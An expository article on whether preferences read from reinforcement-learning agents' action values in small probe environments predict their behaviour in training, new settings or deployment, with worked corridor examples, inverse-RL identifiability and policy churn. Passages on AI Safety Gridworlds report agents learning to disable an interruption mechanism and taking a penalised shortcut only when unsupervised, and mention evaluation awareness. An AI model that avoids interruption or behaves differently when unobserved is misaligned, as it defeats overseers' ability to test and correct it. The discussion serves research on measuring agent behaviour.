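# Do action-value preferences measured in a test environment predict how agents behave elsewhere?

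## What an action-value preference is and what it is asked to predict

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, states that the agent's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

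Many agents of this kind estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. This lets experimenters measure preferences unusually directly. An experimenter puts the agent in a small test scene, reads off the estimates for two actions, and takes the agent to prefer the action with the higher estimate. With people and animals, researchers mostly have to infer preferences from choices (economists call these revealed preferences) or, with people, ask.

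Experimenters usually use the test scene to find out how the agent behaved while it was learning, or how it will behave somewhere new. It is not obvious that they can infer either from two numbers measured in one small scene.

### States, rewards and action values

The simplest environments are gridworlds, which are boards of square cells like a chessboard. The agent occupies one cell and at each step moves left, right, up or down, unless a wall blocks the way. Some cells hold objects that bring a reward or a penalty. The state is the arrangement of everything on the board, including the agent, at a given moment.

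Researchers usually describe such an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, the rewards, and a discount factor, γ, that shrinks a reward for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

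Two quantities follow from this. The state value, V(s), is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards if it follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), also known as the Q-value, is the total it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy from then on. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, write the standard relation between successive action values, the Bellman equation, in a form equivalent to this:

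$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q^{\pi}(s', \pi(s'))\,\right]$$

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the policy picks there, and the expectation averages over the possible next states. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of following the policy from the next state.

Suppose a coin worth 10 lies two cells to the agent's left, γ is 0.9 and nothing else carries a reward. If the agent moves left, it can take the coin on the following step, so the value of "left" is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it moves right, it is then three steps from the coin, so the value of "right" is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The difference of 1.71 depends on where the coin lies, how far away it is and how steeply the agent discounts, not on left and right as such. To learn which of two things an agent favours, an experimenter would therefore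 put them on opposite sides at equal distance, say a red coin to the left and a blue coin to the right, and hope that any remaining difference comes from the coins.

An action-value preference is a preference inferred from one action having a higher estimated value than another in the same state. The action gap is the difference between the values of the two best actions in a state. An agent that follows a greedy policy always takes the action with the highest value, however small the gap.

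A small difference between the action values estimated by one trained network is weak evidence of a preference, because estimates learned from experience always contain some error. Bellemare and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent can either eat cake or abstain. Eating cake gives a reward of 1 but carries an even chance of putting the agent in a permanently bad state, while abstaining gives no reward and changes nothing. They chose the numbers so that abstaining is better by a small amount ε. If the agent's estimates are off by ε, the ranking can reverse, and a greedy agent will then eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst policy available.

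A less obvious limit is that action values compare single departures from a policy, so forecasting a habit requires more information. In the same example, the value of eating cake, −ε, is the value of eating it once and abstaining from then on. An agent that ate cake every time would get −ε/(1 − γ/2), a loss that approaches 2ε as γ approaches 1.

Researchers have adapted the basic comparison in several ways. *When Do Differences Matter?* defines a "preferred action set" containing every action whose value lies within a chosen tolerance of the best one. If the tolerance is near the typical estimation error, a measurement can show no preference, which almost never happens when two numbers are simply compared. In many scenes, more than one first move can lead towards the goal. For a grid task of this sort, *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired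 Reservoir Model* (2026) takes the highest value among the moves that bring the agent closer to its target and subtracts the highest value among all the others, at fixed decision points. *Decoding trust* (2023), a simulation of Q-learning agents in a trust game, tracks the difference between two action values in each state throughout learning. The agents start with the self-interested preference of textbook economics and later switch to the trusting or trustworthy option, so even within one training run, a preference has to be reported with the time it was measured.

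### Agents that have no action values

Only some agents, such as those trained with Q-learning, DQN or Rainbow, have action values that an experimenter can read directly. Q-learning keeps a table with a value for every state and action, and updates those values from experience. DQN, or deep Q-network, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs one value per action. Rainbow is a later refinement of DQN.

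Other widely used methods do not store a value for each action. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which adjusts the policy directly by making an action more probable when it turned out better than expected and less probable when it turned out worse. The difference between the actual and expected outcome is an estimate of the advantage, which *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as how good an action is in a state compared with the other possible actions. To compute it, PPO usually relies on a learned state value, which is trained by penalising the squared difference between the predicted and actual return (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025). The trained agent consists only of a policy and a state value. The same is true of most actor-critic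 agents, the wider family of methods that pair a policy (the actor) with a value estimate (the critic). Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained agents of this type. Each network had one output for the probabilities of eight basic actions and another for the value of the current state.

An experimenter who controls the simulator could reconstruct action values for such an agent by trying each action and adding its reward to the discounted value of the resulting state. But the policy does not use these values to choose actions, and its choices may not match them.

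The usual substitutes for action values are the action probabilities or the choice frequency, which is the share of test episodes in which the agent picks one option over the other. Choice frequency can be measured without access to the inside of the agent. Unlike action values, which are in units of reward, both substitutes are unitless and depend on how much randomness the training encouraged. PPO's objective, for instance, can include a bonus for keeping the policy unpredictable, so that the agent goes on exploring. A 60 per cent probability might therefore reflect a mild preference, or a strong one whose probability the bonus has lowered.

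When a language model acts as an agent, the action values it represents internally may not determine what it does. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, trained a simple readout to recover the relative values of candidate moves from the internal activations of three language models on a small grid. In 34 to 58 per cent of the states they examined, depending on the model, the readout ranked the right move first while the model chose a wrong one. The researchers calculated the "right" values themselves, from path lengths on the part of the map that the model had seen, so the readout measures information present in the network and not the model's own Q-function. A greedy Q-learning agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, whereas a language model has to be tested to see whether its choices follow the values it represents.

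### How experimenters take the measurement

The controlled scene built to measure a preference is the probe environment, or probe. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The experimenter copies the agent at some point in its training and freezes the copy, so that nothing it meets in the probe can change it.
2. The frozen copy goes into the probe, in a state where two actions lead to the two options under comparison.
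3. The experimenter reads the action value of each and subtracts one from the other. If the agent has no action values, the experimenter records its action probabilities, or lets it act through many episodes and counts its choices.
4. The whole exercise is then repeated on agents from other training runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point of the run. Agents with identical training but different seeds can end up with different preferences.

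Köster and colleagues followed this pattern with choice frequencies to test whether agents in a red or a blue group preferred to interact with their own colour. Every 5 million training steps, they placed frozen copies of the agents in a small scene with one red and one blue figure, both unable to move. An episode ended when the agent interacted with one of them or after 1,000 steps. They grouped the results into periods of 30 million steps, with about 50 probe episodes in each, and averaged over agents. A score of 0.5 meant no preference. With only 50 episodes, a single agent with no preference would score between about 0.36 and 0.64 by chance in 19 periods out of 20. Averaging over agents narrows that range.

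Reading action values directly avoids sampling noise of this kind, but the apparent precision can mislead. A frozen network normally gives the same two values each time it is shown the same scene, so repeating the reading adds nothing, and all the variation comes from the training seeds. If twenty seeds agree closely, this kind of training reliably produces this preference in this scene, but the agreement doesn't show whether the preference would hold in a different one.

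### Why the scene is usually small and fixed

The layout of a probe is the position of the agent, the walls, the objects and any other agents in it. Holding the layout constant helps experimenters identify why readings differ. If two agents give different readings in the same layout, the difference must come from the agents. If one agent gives different readings when only the colour of an object has changed, the colour must be responsible. If the walls and distances change as well, neither conclusion follows, because the layout could also explain the difference.

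DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is an early and influential example of the approach. It presents a suite of scenes, none larger than ten cells by ten, built around eight safety problems. The designers chose gridworlds because they make learning simple and limit confounding factors. Most of the scenes have a goal cell worth 50 points and deduct a point per step. In one, the way to the goal passes through a cell that stops the agent half the time, and a button off the direct route disables the interruption. The designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone. A2C, an actor-critic agent, learned to press it, while Rainbow was indifferent to interruption.

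These experiments differ from an action-value probe in two respects. Leike and colleagues scored what the agents did, even for Rainbow, whose action values they could have read. They also trained the agents in the scenes themselves, for a million steps with each of 20 seeds, and then dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce variance. Dropping runs makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it would be a poor practice for measuring preferences, because the discarded runs might be the ones that produced agents with unusual preferences.

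One of the scenes did separate training from testing. The agents learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, then were tested with the bridge moved by one cell. Rainbow's average score in the test was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. A measurement taken before the bridge was moved would presumably have shown a strong preference for the action that led onto it.

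Leike and colleagues thought that an algorithm that fails in such simple environments is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder, but they also warned that a test suite can show that a problem exists and never that it is absent. Both points also apply to preference probes. If the layout is fixed, so are the distances, the obstacles, the side on which each option lies and the presence of other agents. Any of these may have affected the measured preference, and changing the layout can even reverse it. Köster and colleagues partly guarded against this by randomizing the positions of the two figures in each episode, so that a habit of turning left could not be mistaken for a preference for red.

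### What the measurement should forecast

A target environment is the setting we want to use the probe to learn about. It may be the training environment, a new environment or deployment, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

When an action-value preference is used to infer how the agent behaved during training, an agent that prefers red in the probe is presumed to have gone for red while it was learning. This seems the easiest case, since the same network did both, but what agents did in training can still differ from what they valued. The frozen copy records only one moment, and agents in training also take random actions to explore.

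A claim about a new environment is a prediction about scenes the agent has never encountered. Some of these differ from its training scenes only in detail. Others are out of distribution, meaning unlike anything it was trained on, and its value estimates for them may be little better than guesses. An agent may also keep competently pursuing a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

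Deployment adds conditions that the experimenter does not control and often cannot list beforehand. The agent may also be able to tell deployment from testing. Leike and colleagues built a small version of this problem, in which a shortcut carried a penalty of 30 points only in episodes with a supervisor present. Both of their agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. If the experimenters had measured preferences only in supervised episodes, they would have found that the agents avoided the shortcut. The corresponding worry with language models is evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognizes it is being tested.

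A measurement's predictive validity is how well it predicts the behaviour it is meant to predict. The weakest form of success is getting the direction right. For example, an agent that favoured red over blue in the probe also chooses red more often than blue in the target environment. Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which the predicted direction is correct. For a choice between two options, random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

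Predicting the strength of a preference is harder. An agent with a large gap in the probe should, for example, walk further out of its way for red than an agent with a small one. But multiplying every reward by ten multiplies every action value by ten and leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, so gaps from agents trained on different reward scales can't be compared until they are converted to a common scale.

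The hardest thing to predict is how often the agent will end up with red. This depends partly on the rule that turns values into actions. A greedy agent always takes the higher-valued of two actions, whether the gap between their values is 0.01 or 5. If the odds of choosing the better action instead grow exponentially with the gap, an agent would take it about 73 per cent of the time at a gap of 1. Frequency also depends on what the environment offers. If red turns up in only a tenth of episodes, the agent can't end up with it more often than that, however strongly it prefers red. A probe might therefore correctly identify which option an agent prefers without predicting how often a deployed system will choose it.

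There are broadly three views of what a successful measurement has found. On one view, training has given the agent a preference that it keeps from one environment to another, so any situation that offers both options will reveal it, apart from some noise.

On another view, an action-value preference belongs to the agent and the situation together, so a measurement from the probe describes the agent only in the probe. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) come close to this view in *Position*, where they hold that a language-model agent's behaviour does not separate cleanly from its context and that the proper unit of analysis is the "agent-in-environment".

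The remaining view is that preferences measured in one environment predict behaviour in others only under conditions that can be stated, such as when both options are equally easy to reach and the agent has encountered both in training. Cherep and colleagues also propose testing whether behaviour stays stable across settings that present a similar underlying choice. Such tests could identify these conditions, if there are any.

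## How a change of layout can reverse or hide a preference

Distance is one such condition, as a simple environment shows. An agent stands at a fork in a corridor, with object A at the end of the left passage and object B at the end of the right one. Collecting A gives a reward of 1, collecting B gives 0.8, and nothing else gives a reward. A door shuts behind the agent when it enters a passage, and the episode ends when it collects an object. With a discount factor of 0.9, an object n steps away is worth its reward times 0.9 to the power n − 1.

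Suppose both objects are three steps away. Going left, toward A, is then worth 1 × 0.9² = 0.81 and going right, toward B, is worth 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648, so the agent prefers A by 0.162. If A is instead six steps away, going left is worth 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 and going right is still worth 0.648, so the agent heads for B, although its rewards and discount factor haven't changed. An experimenter who tested only the second layout could correctly report that the agent goes for B there, but not that B is more rewarding.

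The agent chooses A as long as

$$0.9^{\,n_A-1} > 0.8 \times 0.9^{\,n_B-1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad 0.9^{\,n_A-n_B} > 0.8$$

where n_A and n_B are the distances to the two objects. Since 0.9² is 0.81 and 0.9³ is 0.729, the preference reverses once A is at least three steps further away than B. With B fixed at three steps, the values are as follows.

| Distance to A | Value of left | Value of right | Difference |
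|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.810 | 0.648 | +0.162 |
| 4 steps | 0.729 | 0.648 | +0.081 |
| 5 steps | 0.656 | 0.648 | +0.008 |
| 6 steps | 0.590 | 0.648 | −0.058 |

At five steps, the layout hides the preference without reversing it. The gap is 0.008, which could easily be smaller than the error in a trained network's estimates, and a measurement with a tolerance of 0.01 would show no preference. Moving both objects away has a similar effect. At 30 steps each, the values are 0.047 and 0.038, so the ranking is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 0.162 to 0.009.

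The distance at which the agent switches to B also depends on the discount factor. At 0.99, A would have to be 23 steps further away, while at 0.5 a single extra step would be enough. Two agents with identical rewards can therefore show opposite preferences in the same probe. A wall that adds a three-step detour on the way to A has the same effect as moving A three steps further away. An unreliable passage can also reverse the preference. If the left passage led to A only three times in four, and otherwise to nothing, going left from the original position would be worth 0.75 × 0.81 = 0.61, which is again less than 0.648.

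### Different goals that give the same reading

Conversely, a layout can make two agents with different goals look alike. Suppose a second agent receives 1 for reaching the left end of the corridor and 0.8 for reaching the right end, regardless of what is at either end. In the original probe, its action values are 0.81 for left and 0.648 for right, the same as those of the agent that seeks A. If A was also on the left throughout training, both agents received the same rewards at the same times, so their training records would not distinguish them either.

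The two agents differ once the objects change places. The A-seeker's values are now 0.648 for left and 0.81 for right, while the second agent's values are unchanged. Someone who had seen only the first layout would have predicted that both agents would follow A to the right, and would have been wrong about the second.

More seeds would not have revealed this, because both kinds of agent would give the same results in the original probe. Köster and colleagues randomized the sides, which distinguishes the two goals. But randomizing the sides can't distinguish a preference for A from a preference for a feature that A always has, and trained agents do confuse an object's colour with its shape in this way.

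In the first example, the agent's choice changed although its goal had not, so a probe that gives different results across layouts does not necessarily show that the goal is unstable. In the second, the choice stayed the same because the agent had never been seeking A, so getting the same result in many layouts does not necessarily show that the agent has the expected goal.

### What goes into an action value

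Both results follow from the Bellman equation, in which an action's value depends on the agent's rewards, the environment's transitions, the discount factor and the agent's later policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the underlying difficulty as separating immediate rewards from preferences over future states.

Experimenters can sometimes correct for distance and discounting. For example, dividing 0.59 by 0.9⁵ gives A's reward of 1. They can more easily overlook the effect of the agent's later policy, which the doors in the corridor were meant to remove by stopping the agent from turning back. Suppose there are no doors, both objects start three steps away, and the agent takes one step to the right. B is now two steps away and worth 0.72, while A is four steps away and worth 0.729, so the best policy is to go back for A. The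 value of "right" is therefore 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, rather than the 0.648 it would be if the agent had to continue to B.

The gap of 0.154 between the values of left and right is the value the agent loses by wasting two steps before it collects A. An experimenter might mistake it for the strength of the agent's preference for A over B, but both values would be the same if B gave no reward, or any reward below 0.81.

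### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, is directly relevant to whether a preference will carry over to another environment. Cao and colleagues point out that any reward that reproduces an agent's present behaviour is enough to imitate it, but predicting its actions in a changed environment may require knowing the specific reward it faces.

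In general, behaviour does not reveal that reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), used the term "degeneracy" for the problem that a large set of reward functions would make any observed policy optimal. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but this is not guaranteed to be the agent's actual reward.

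Ng, Harada and Russell had already identified an important family of indistinguishable rewards in 1999. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state and adds a term to every reward:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to its reward and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole episode, these terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, provided that the potential is zero where episodes end. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the ordering of policies stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shaping lowers the optimal value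 of every action in a state by that state's potential, Φ(s), so the difference between two actions does not change.

The corridor shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the doors are back in place, both objects are three steps away, and the potential of each position is its value under the best policy. This is 0.81 at the fork, 0.9 one step to the left and 0.72 one step to the right. The shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 for entering the left passage and 0.9 × 0.72 − 0.81 = −0.162 for entering the right passage. The shaped rewards for collecting A and B are both zero, because the potential of the last position before each object cancels the object's reward. An agent trained on this shaped reward still goes left, but only because it is penalized for turning right at the fork, and its action gap is still 0.162.

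Cao and colleagues worked out how much an agent's policy leaves undetermined about its rewards in a fixed environment, when the agent receives a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such an agent chooses every action with some probability, so its behaviour is more informative than a greedy agent's. Even so, for any observed policy and any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both. An environment with n states and k actions has n × k rewards to determine, but the policy provides only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. On a grid of 25 cells with four moves, the policy provides 75 independent numbers for 100 rewards, which leaves 25 degrees of freedom.

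For these agents, the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities is proportional to the difference between the two action values. Measuring these differences in every state therefore reveals no more about the reward than observing the policy would. The missing information is in the levels of the action values, which preference probes discard when they subtract one value from another. Experimenters who have the levels and know the transitions, the discount factor and the policy can recover the immediate reward by subtracting the discounted value of what follows an action from the value of the action itself and correcting for the bonus.

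Even if the levels were kept, the calculation would pass errors on to the inferred rewards, because a trained network's estimates seldom satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. If A were always on the left, the calculation would also show only that the reward arrives on the last step, not whether it is for reaching A or for reaching the left end.

### How several environments narrow the possibilities

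Varying the layout helps even when we can observe only the agent's choices. When the objects are equally far away, choosing A shows only that B's reward is smaller. Moving A back one step at a time shows roughly how much smaller. The agent still chooses A when it is two steps further away than B, but switches to B at three. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, B's reward must be between 0.729 and 0.81 times A's, which is consistent with the true ratio of 0.8.

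Cao and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Suppose two agents of the type they study have the same reward function but different discount factors or sufficiently different transitions. If both act optimally, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this with two environments, with three, and with a single environment and two discount factors. The constant doesn't affect behaviour in a task that never ends, but it would in the corridor, because a bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to put off collecting anything.

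If the agent's actions have nearly the same consequences in both environments, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Assuming the wrong discount factor can also lead to a wrong inference. An experimenter who assumed a discount factor of 0.95 in the corridor would infer from the same switch that B's reward is between 0.857 and 0.903 times A's, a range that excludes the true ratio. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows more generally that, with the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that reproduce the observed policies may not contain the true one.

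A greater problem for probes is the assumption that the agent acts optimally in every environment. A frozen copy of a trained agent can't learn a new layout. If it takes B because it failed to find the route to A, anyone who assumes it acted optimally will wrongly infer that it prefers B.

Other agents are also part of the environment, and changing them can be informative in the same way. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents that care about their own rewards and, to some degree, about the average reward of their companions. Even if an observer knows how altruistic each agent is, watching a single group determines the agents' own rewards only up to shaping. Watching an agent in two groups is like watching it in two environments, because different companions change the consequences of its actions. If the groups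 differ enough, the observer can determine a purely selfish agent's reward up to a constant. For an agent that cares about others, the observer must also see its companions in more than one group.

The model assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone. Köster and colleagues set out to test whether agents favour their own colour, which would violate that assumption.

### When an advantage is mistaken for a reward

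The fine for turning right at the fork is an advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. Both actions in a probe start from the same state, so the difference between their values (the action gap) equals the difference between their advantages. An experimenter who reads the action gap as how much more the agent likes A than B is treating an advantage as a reward.

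Using the advantages as rewards may do no harm within the same environment, where they lead to the same behaviour as the original rewards. But if someone locks the door to the left passage, the transitions change, and an agent that tries to go left stays at the fork. With the original rewards, the best policy is now to go right and collect B. With the advantages as rewards, turning right still gives −0.162 and pushing against the locked door gives 0, so the best policy is to push against the door for ever.

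Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in a method for learning rewards from demonstrations. The method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's actions from a learner's and builds a reward from it. In its simplest form, the method learns the expert's advantage function. They found that this reward often just encouraged the learner to copy the expert, even after the environment had changed in ways that made copying a bad idea.

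They also proved that a reward carries over to every possible set of transitions only if it depends on the state alone, not the action. They therefore split the learned function into a reward for the current state and a separate shaping term. They reported that rewards learned this way still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after significant changes in the dynamics, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

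The guarantee applies only if the true reward also depends on the state alone and the environment meets certain technical conditions. The restriction also doesn't help with the second agent in the corridor, because "being where A is" and "being at the left end" are both properties of the state.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, examine a similar mistake in training from human judgements. People choose between two short stretches of behaviour, and a model learns a score that explains their choices. Developers usually assume that people compare the reward each stretch collects. If people instead judge how far each stretch departs from the best decisions, the model learns an approximation of the advantage.

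Knox and colleagues find that using an exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged in the same environment. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and every other action has a negative one, so an agent can do no better than take the best action each time. With an estimated advantage, errors may give a positive total to a sequence of actions that returns to its starting point, and an agent can then gain by repeating that sequence endlessly. So a score can rank the actions in each state correctly and still produce bad behaviour when used as a reward, even in an unchanged environment.

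### Separating what an agent values from what it expects

So far the experimenter has had action values for a single goal. Each value depends on both how much the agent values an object and how far away it expects the object to be, so the experimenter can't work out either from one value alone. For example, a value of 0.59 for going left fits an agent that values A at 1 and expects to reach it in six steps, but also one that values A at 0.729 and expects to reach it in three.

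Testing the agent with a second goal could distinguish the two. Some agents are goal-conditioned, meaning they take a description of a goal as input and produce action values for it. An experimenter could give such an agent the goal of reaching A's position, with a reward of 1 for arriving, and read its value for going left. A value of 0.59 would show that the agent expects six steps, and a value of 0.81 that it expects three. The experimenter could then work out how much the agent values A.

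*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) develops this idea into P-learning, a method for extracting a world model (a full account of where each action leads) from an agent's action values. P-learning keeps the values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until the Bellman equation is satisfied, whereas ordinary Q-learning keeps the environment fixed and adjusts the values.

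Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite environment without randomness, exact action values for one goal are enough to determine the transitions for almost every reward function. In a finite environment with randomness, exact action values for as many goals as there are states are enough, again for almost every reward function. Measuring more policies or discount factors for a single goal is not a general substitute, because they construct environments in which no number of policies or discount factors would determine the transitions.

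In practice, a few goals were often enough to recover the world model. On FourRooms, a standard gridworld, recovery was nearly perfect with one goal when there was no randomness, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, agents trained on four target positions for the fingertip. Their learned action values were only roughly right, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted world model had an error of 0.00012.

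Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside that model, and these were close to optimal for goals the original agent never had, including reaching a particular rotation speed. The researchers supplied both the new goals and the new policies, so this is evidence about what the action values contain, not about how the original agent would behave. The error of 0.57 also matters for preference measurement, because a probe reads the action values themselves.

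Letcher and colleagues ran an experiment that bears more directly on separating an agent's values from its expectations. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, they trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain velocities. The world models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true environment. The agents had apparently learned the same expectations despite having quite different goals. They also seemed to share some errors, although these might have come from the extraction method.

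P-learning works only for agents that have action values, and it requires the experimenter to know the reward for each goal. Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large environments or covered environments that the agent can only partly observe. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from behaviour and known transitions, while P-learning infers transitions from action values, the policy and known rewards, so neither method can recover both rewards and transitions at once.

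An experimenter who assumes the wrong reward can therefore mistake a difference in goals for a difference in expectations. When A and B change places, the agent that heads for the left end still has a value of 0.81 for going left. If the experimenter assumes that the agent gets its reward from A, the extracted model will describe an agent that wrongly expects to find A on the left. To avoid this mistake, the experimenter must first recover the agent's expectations from goals whose rewards are known, then use those expectations to interpret its values for A and B.

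## Whether the preference describes behaviour during training

An experimenter who has interpreted a preference correctly may still be wrong about what the agent did during training. In the corridor example, going left is worth 0.81 and going right is worth 0.648. If a frozen copy of the trained agent gives exactly these values, the agent may have gone left nearly every time during training or only slightly more than half the time, depending on how it explored.

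### From values to choices

An agent in training has to try actions that currently look worse to find out whether any of them are better. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, described in lecture slides from IIT Delhi, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with probability ε (epsilon) it picks an action at random. If the agent can go left or right, estimates a higher value for left, and has ε set to 0.1, it goes left 95 per cent of the time, 90 per cent because of the higher estimate and 5 per cent by random choice.

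Softmax, another common rule, takes the size of the gap into account. It makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its value divided by a temperature, τ. With two actions, this gives

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}))/\tau}}$$

The table shows how often the agent would go left under each rule, with this gap and with the 0.008 gap that results from moving A back to five steps.

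| Exploration rule | Gap of 0.162 | Gap of 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 95% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.1 | 83% | 52% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 54% | 50% |

Under epsilon-greedy, an experimenter can infer from the choice frequency which action the agent valued more, but not how much more. Under softmax, the experimenter can infer both if they know the temperature. Many training programmes lower ε or the temperature over time, so a frequency averaged over all of training mixes several rows of the table.

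The result also depends on what the experimenter counts as a choice. Without the doors, an agent that takes a random step to the right can turn back. At ε = 0.1 it would still go left on 95 per cent of its visits to the fork, but would collect A in about 99.7 per cent of episodes.

### Values for a policy the agent did not follow

Some learning methods produce values for a policy that differs from the one the agent follows in training. After every step, Q-learning and its close relative SARSA move the value of the action just taken towards a target based on the Bellman equation. Their targets are

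$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

where r is the reward just received and a′ in the SARSA target is the action that the agent actually takes next, even if it is a random one. Q-learning therefore estimates what an action is worth to an agent that will make no exploratory moves afterwards. SARSA estimates what it is worth to an agent that will go on exploring.

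The standard illustration is cliff walking. The agent must cross a gridworld from one bottom corner to the other, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest route runs along the edge, but with ε at 0.1 and four directions to choose from, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off by accident in each cell. Over ten cells, the expected penalty is roughly 25 points, while a route one row further from the edge takes only two extra steps.

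Q-learning leaves these random slips out of its values. In the cell just above the start, it values moving along the edge at −12 and moving up a row at −14. SARSA includes the slips and learns a longer, safer route through the upper part of the grid. A probe in that cell would therefore find opposite preferences in two agents that had the same rewards and explored equally often. The SARSA agent has only learned to allow for its own random moves, so its preference isn't evidence of a stronger aversion to the cliff. If ε gradually falls to zero, both methods settle on the route along the edge.

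The probe correctly indicates that the Q-learning agent favoured the edge in training. But the agent's value of −12 overstates the rewards it collected, because it kept falling off. The SARSA agent's values match its rewards in training, but they can mislead in the probe. A frozen copy with exploration switched off still takes the detour, although it no longer makes the slips that made the detour worthwhile.

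The difference in values can be large. The University of British Columbia teaches the two methods with a six-state world in which both agents take the greedy action 80 per cent of the time. The Q-learning agent in UBC (2019) starts by going up, the quick way to a reward of 10, while the SARSA agent in UBC (2021) goes right to avoid risking a penalty of 100. In the other five states, the SARSA agent's values for the same actions are about half as high after 40 million iterations, for example 8.1 against 17.5 in one state and 15.6 against 26.8 in another.

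### How often the preferred action changes

In deep reinforcement learning, an agent's preferred action can change quickly during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this on 15 Atari games in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They compared each agent's network with a version one update older, using states from the agent's stored experience. A single update changed the highest-valued action in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN, a version of DQN designed to reduce overestimation, and in about 6 per cent for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. They estimate that an agent like DQN, which makes about 10 million updates in training, changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state.

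Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 per cent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the correct answer is roughly one.

These changes do not always accumulate. In some games, such as Gravitar, policies many updates apart differed much more than neighbouring ones. In Skiing, the difference after 100 updates was hardly greater than after one, which suggests that updates were switching the policy back and forth between the same actions. An experimenter who tested one saved copy of such an agent could find a different preference in the copy saved one update later, even though neither preference was part of a lasting trend.

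An agent's preferred actions can keep changing while its score stays steady. On Pong, about 5 per cent of DoubleDQN's preferred actions still changed with each update, although its play had arguably become optimal. Preferences can also be steadier in an agent that plays badly. On Freeway, two of three runs collapsed to a score of zero, and their preferred actions changed much less than those of the successful run.

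Churn also affects what the agent does. DoubleDQN normally lowers ε from 1 to 0.01 during the first 2 per cent of training. When Schaul and colleagues set ε to zero after that point, the agents still learned well in many games, because their changing preferences led them to try different actions. When the researchers also let an older copy of the network choose the actions, which removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour, performance collapsed in most games. So even an agent that always takes its highest-valued action can produce a training record that no single frozen copy of it would reproduce.

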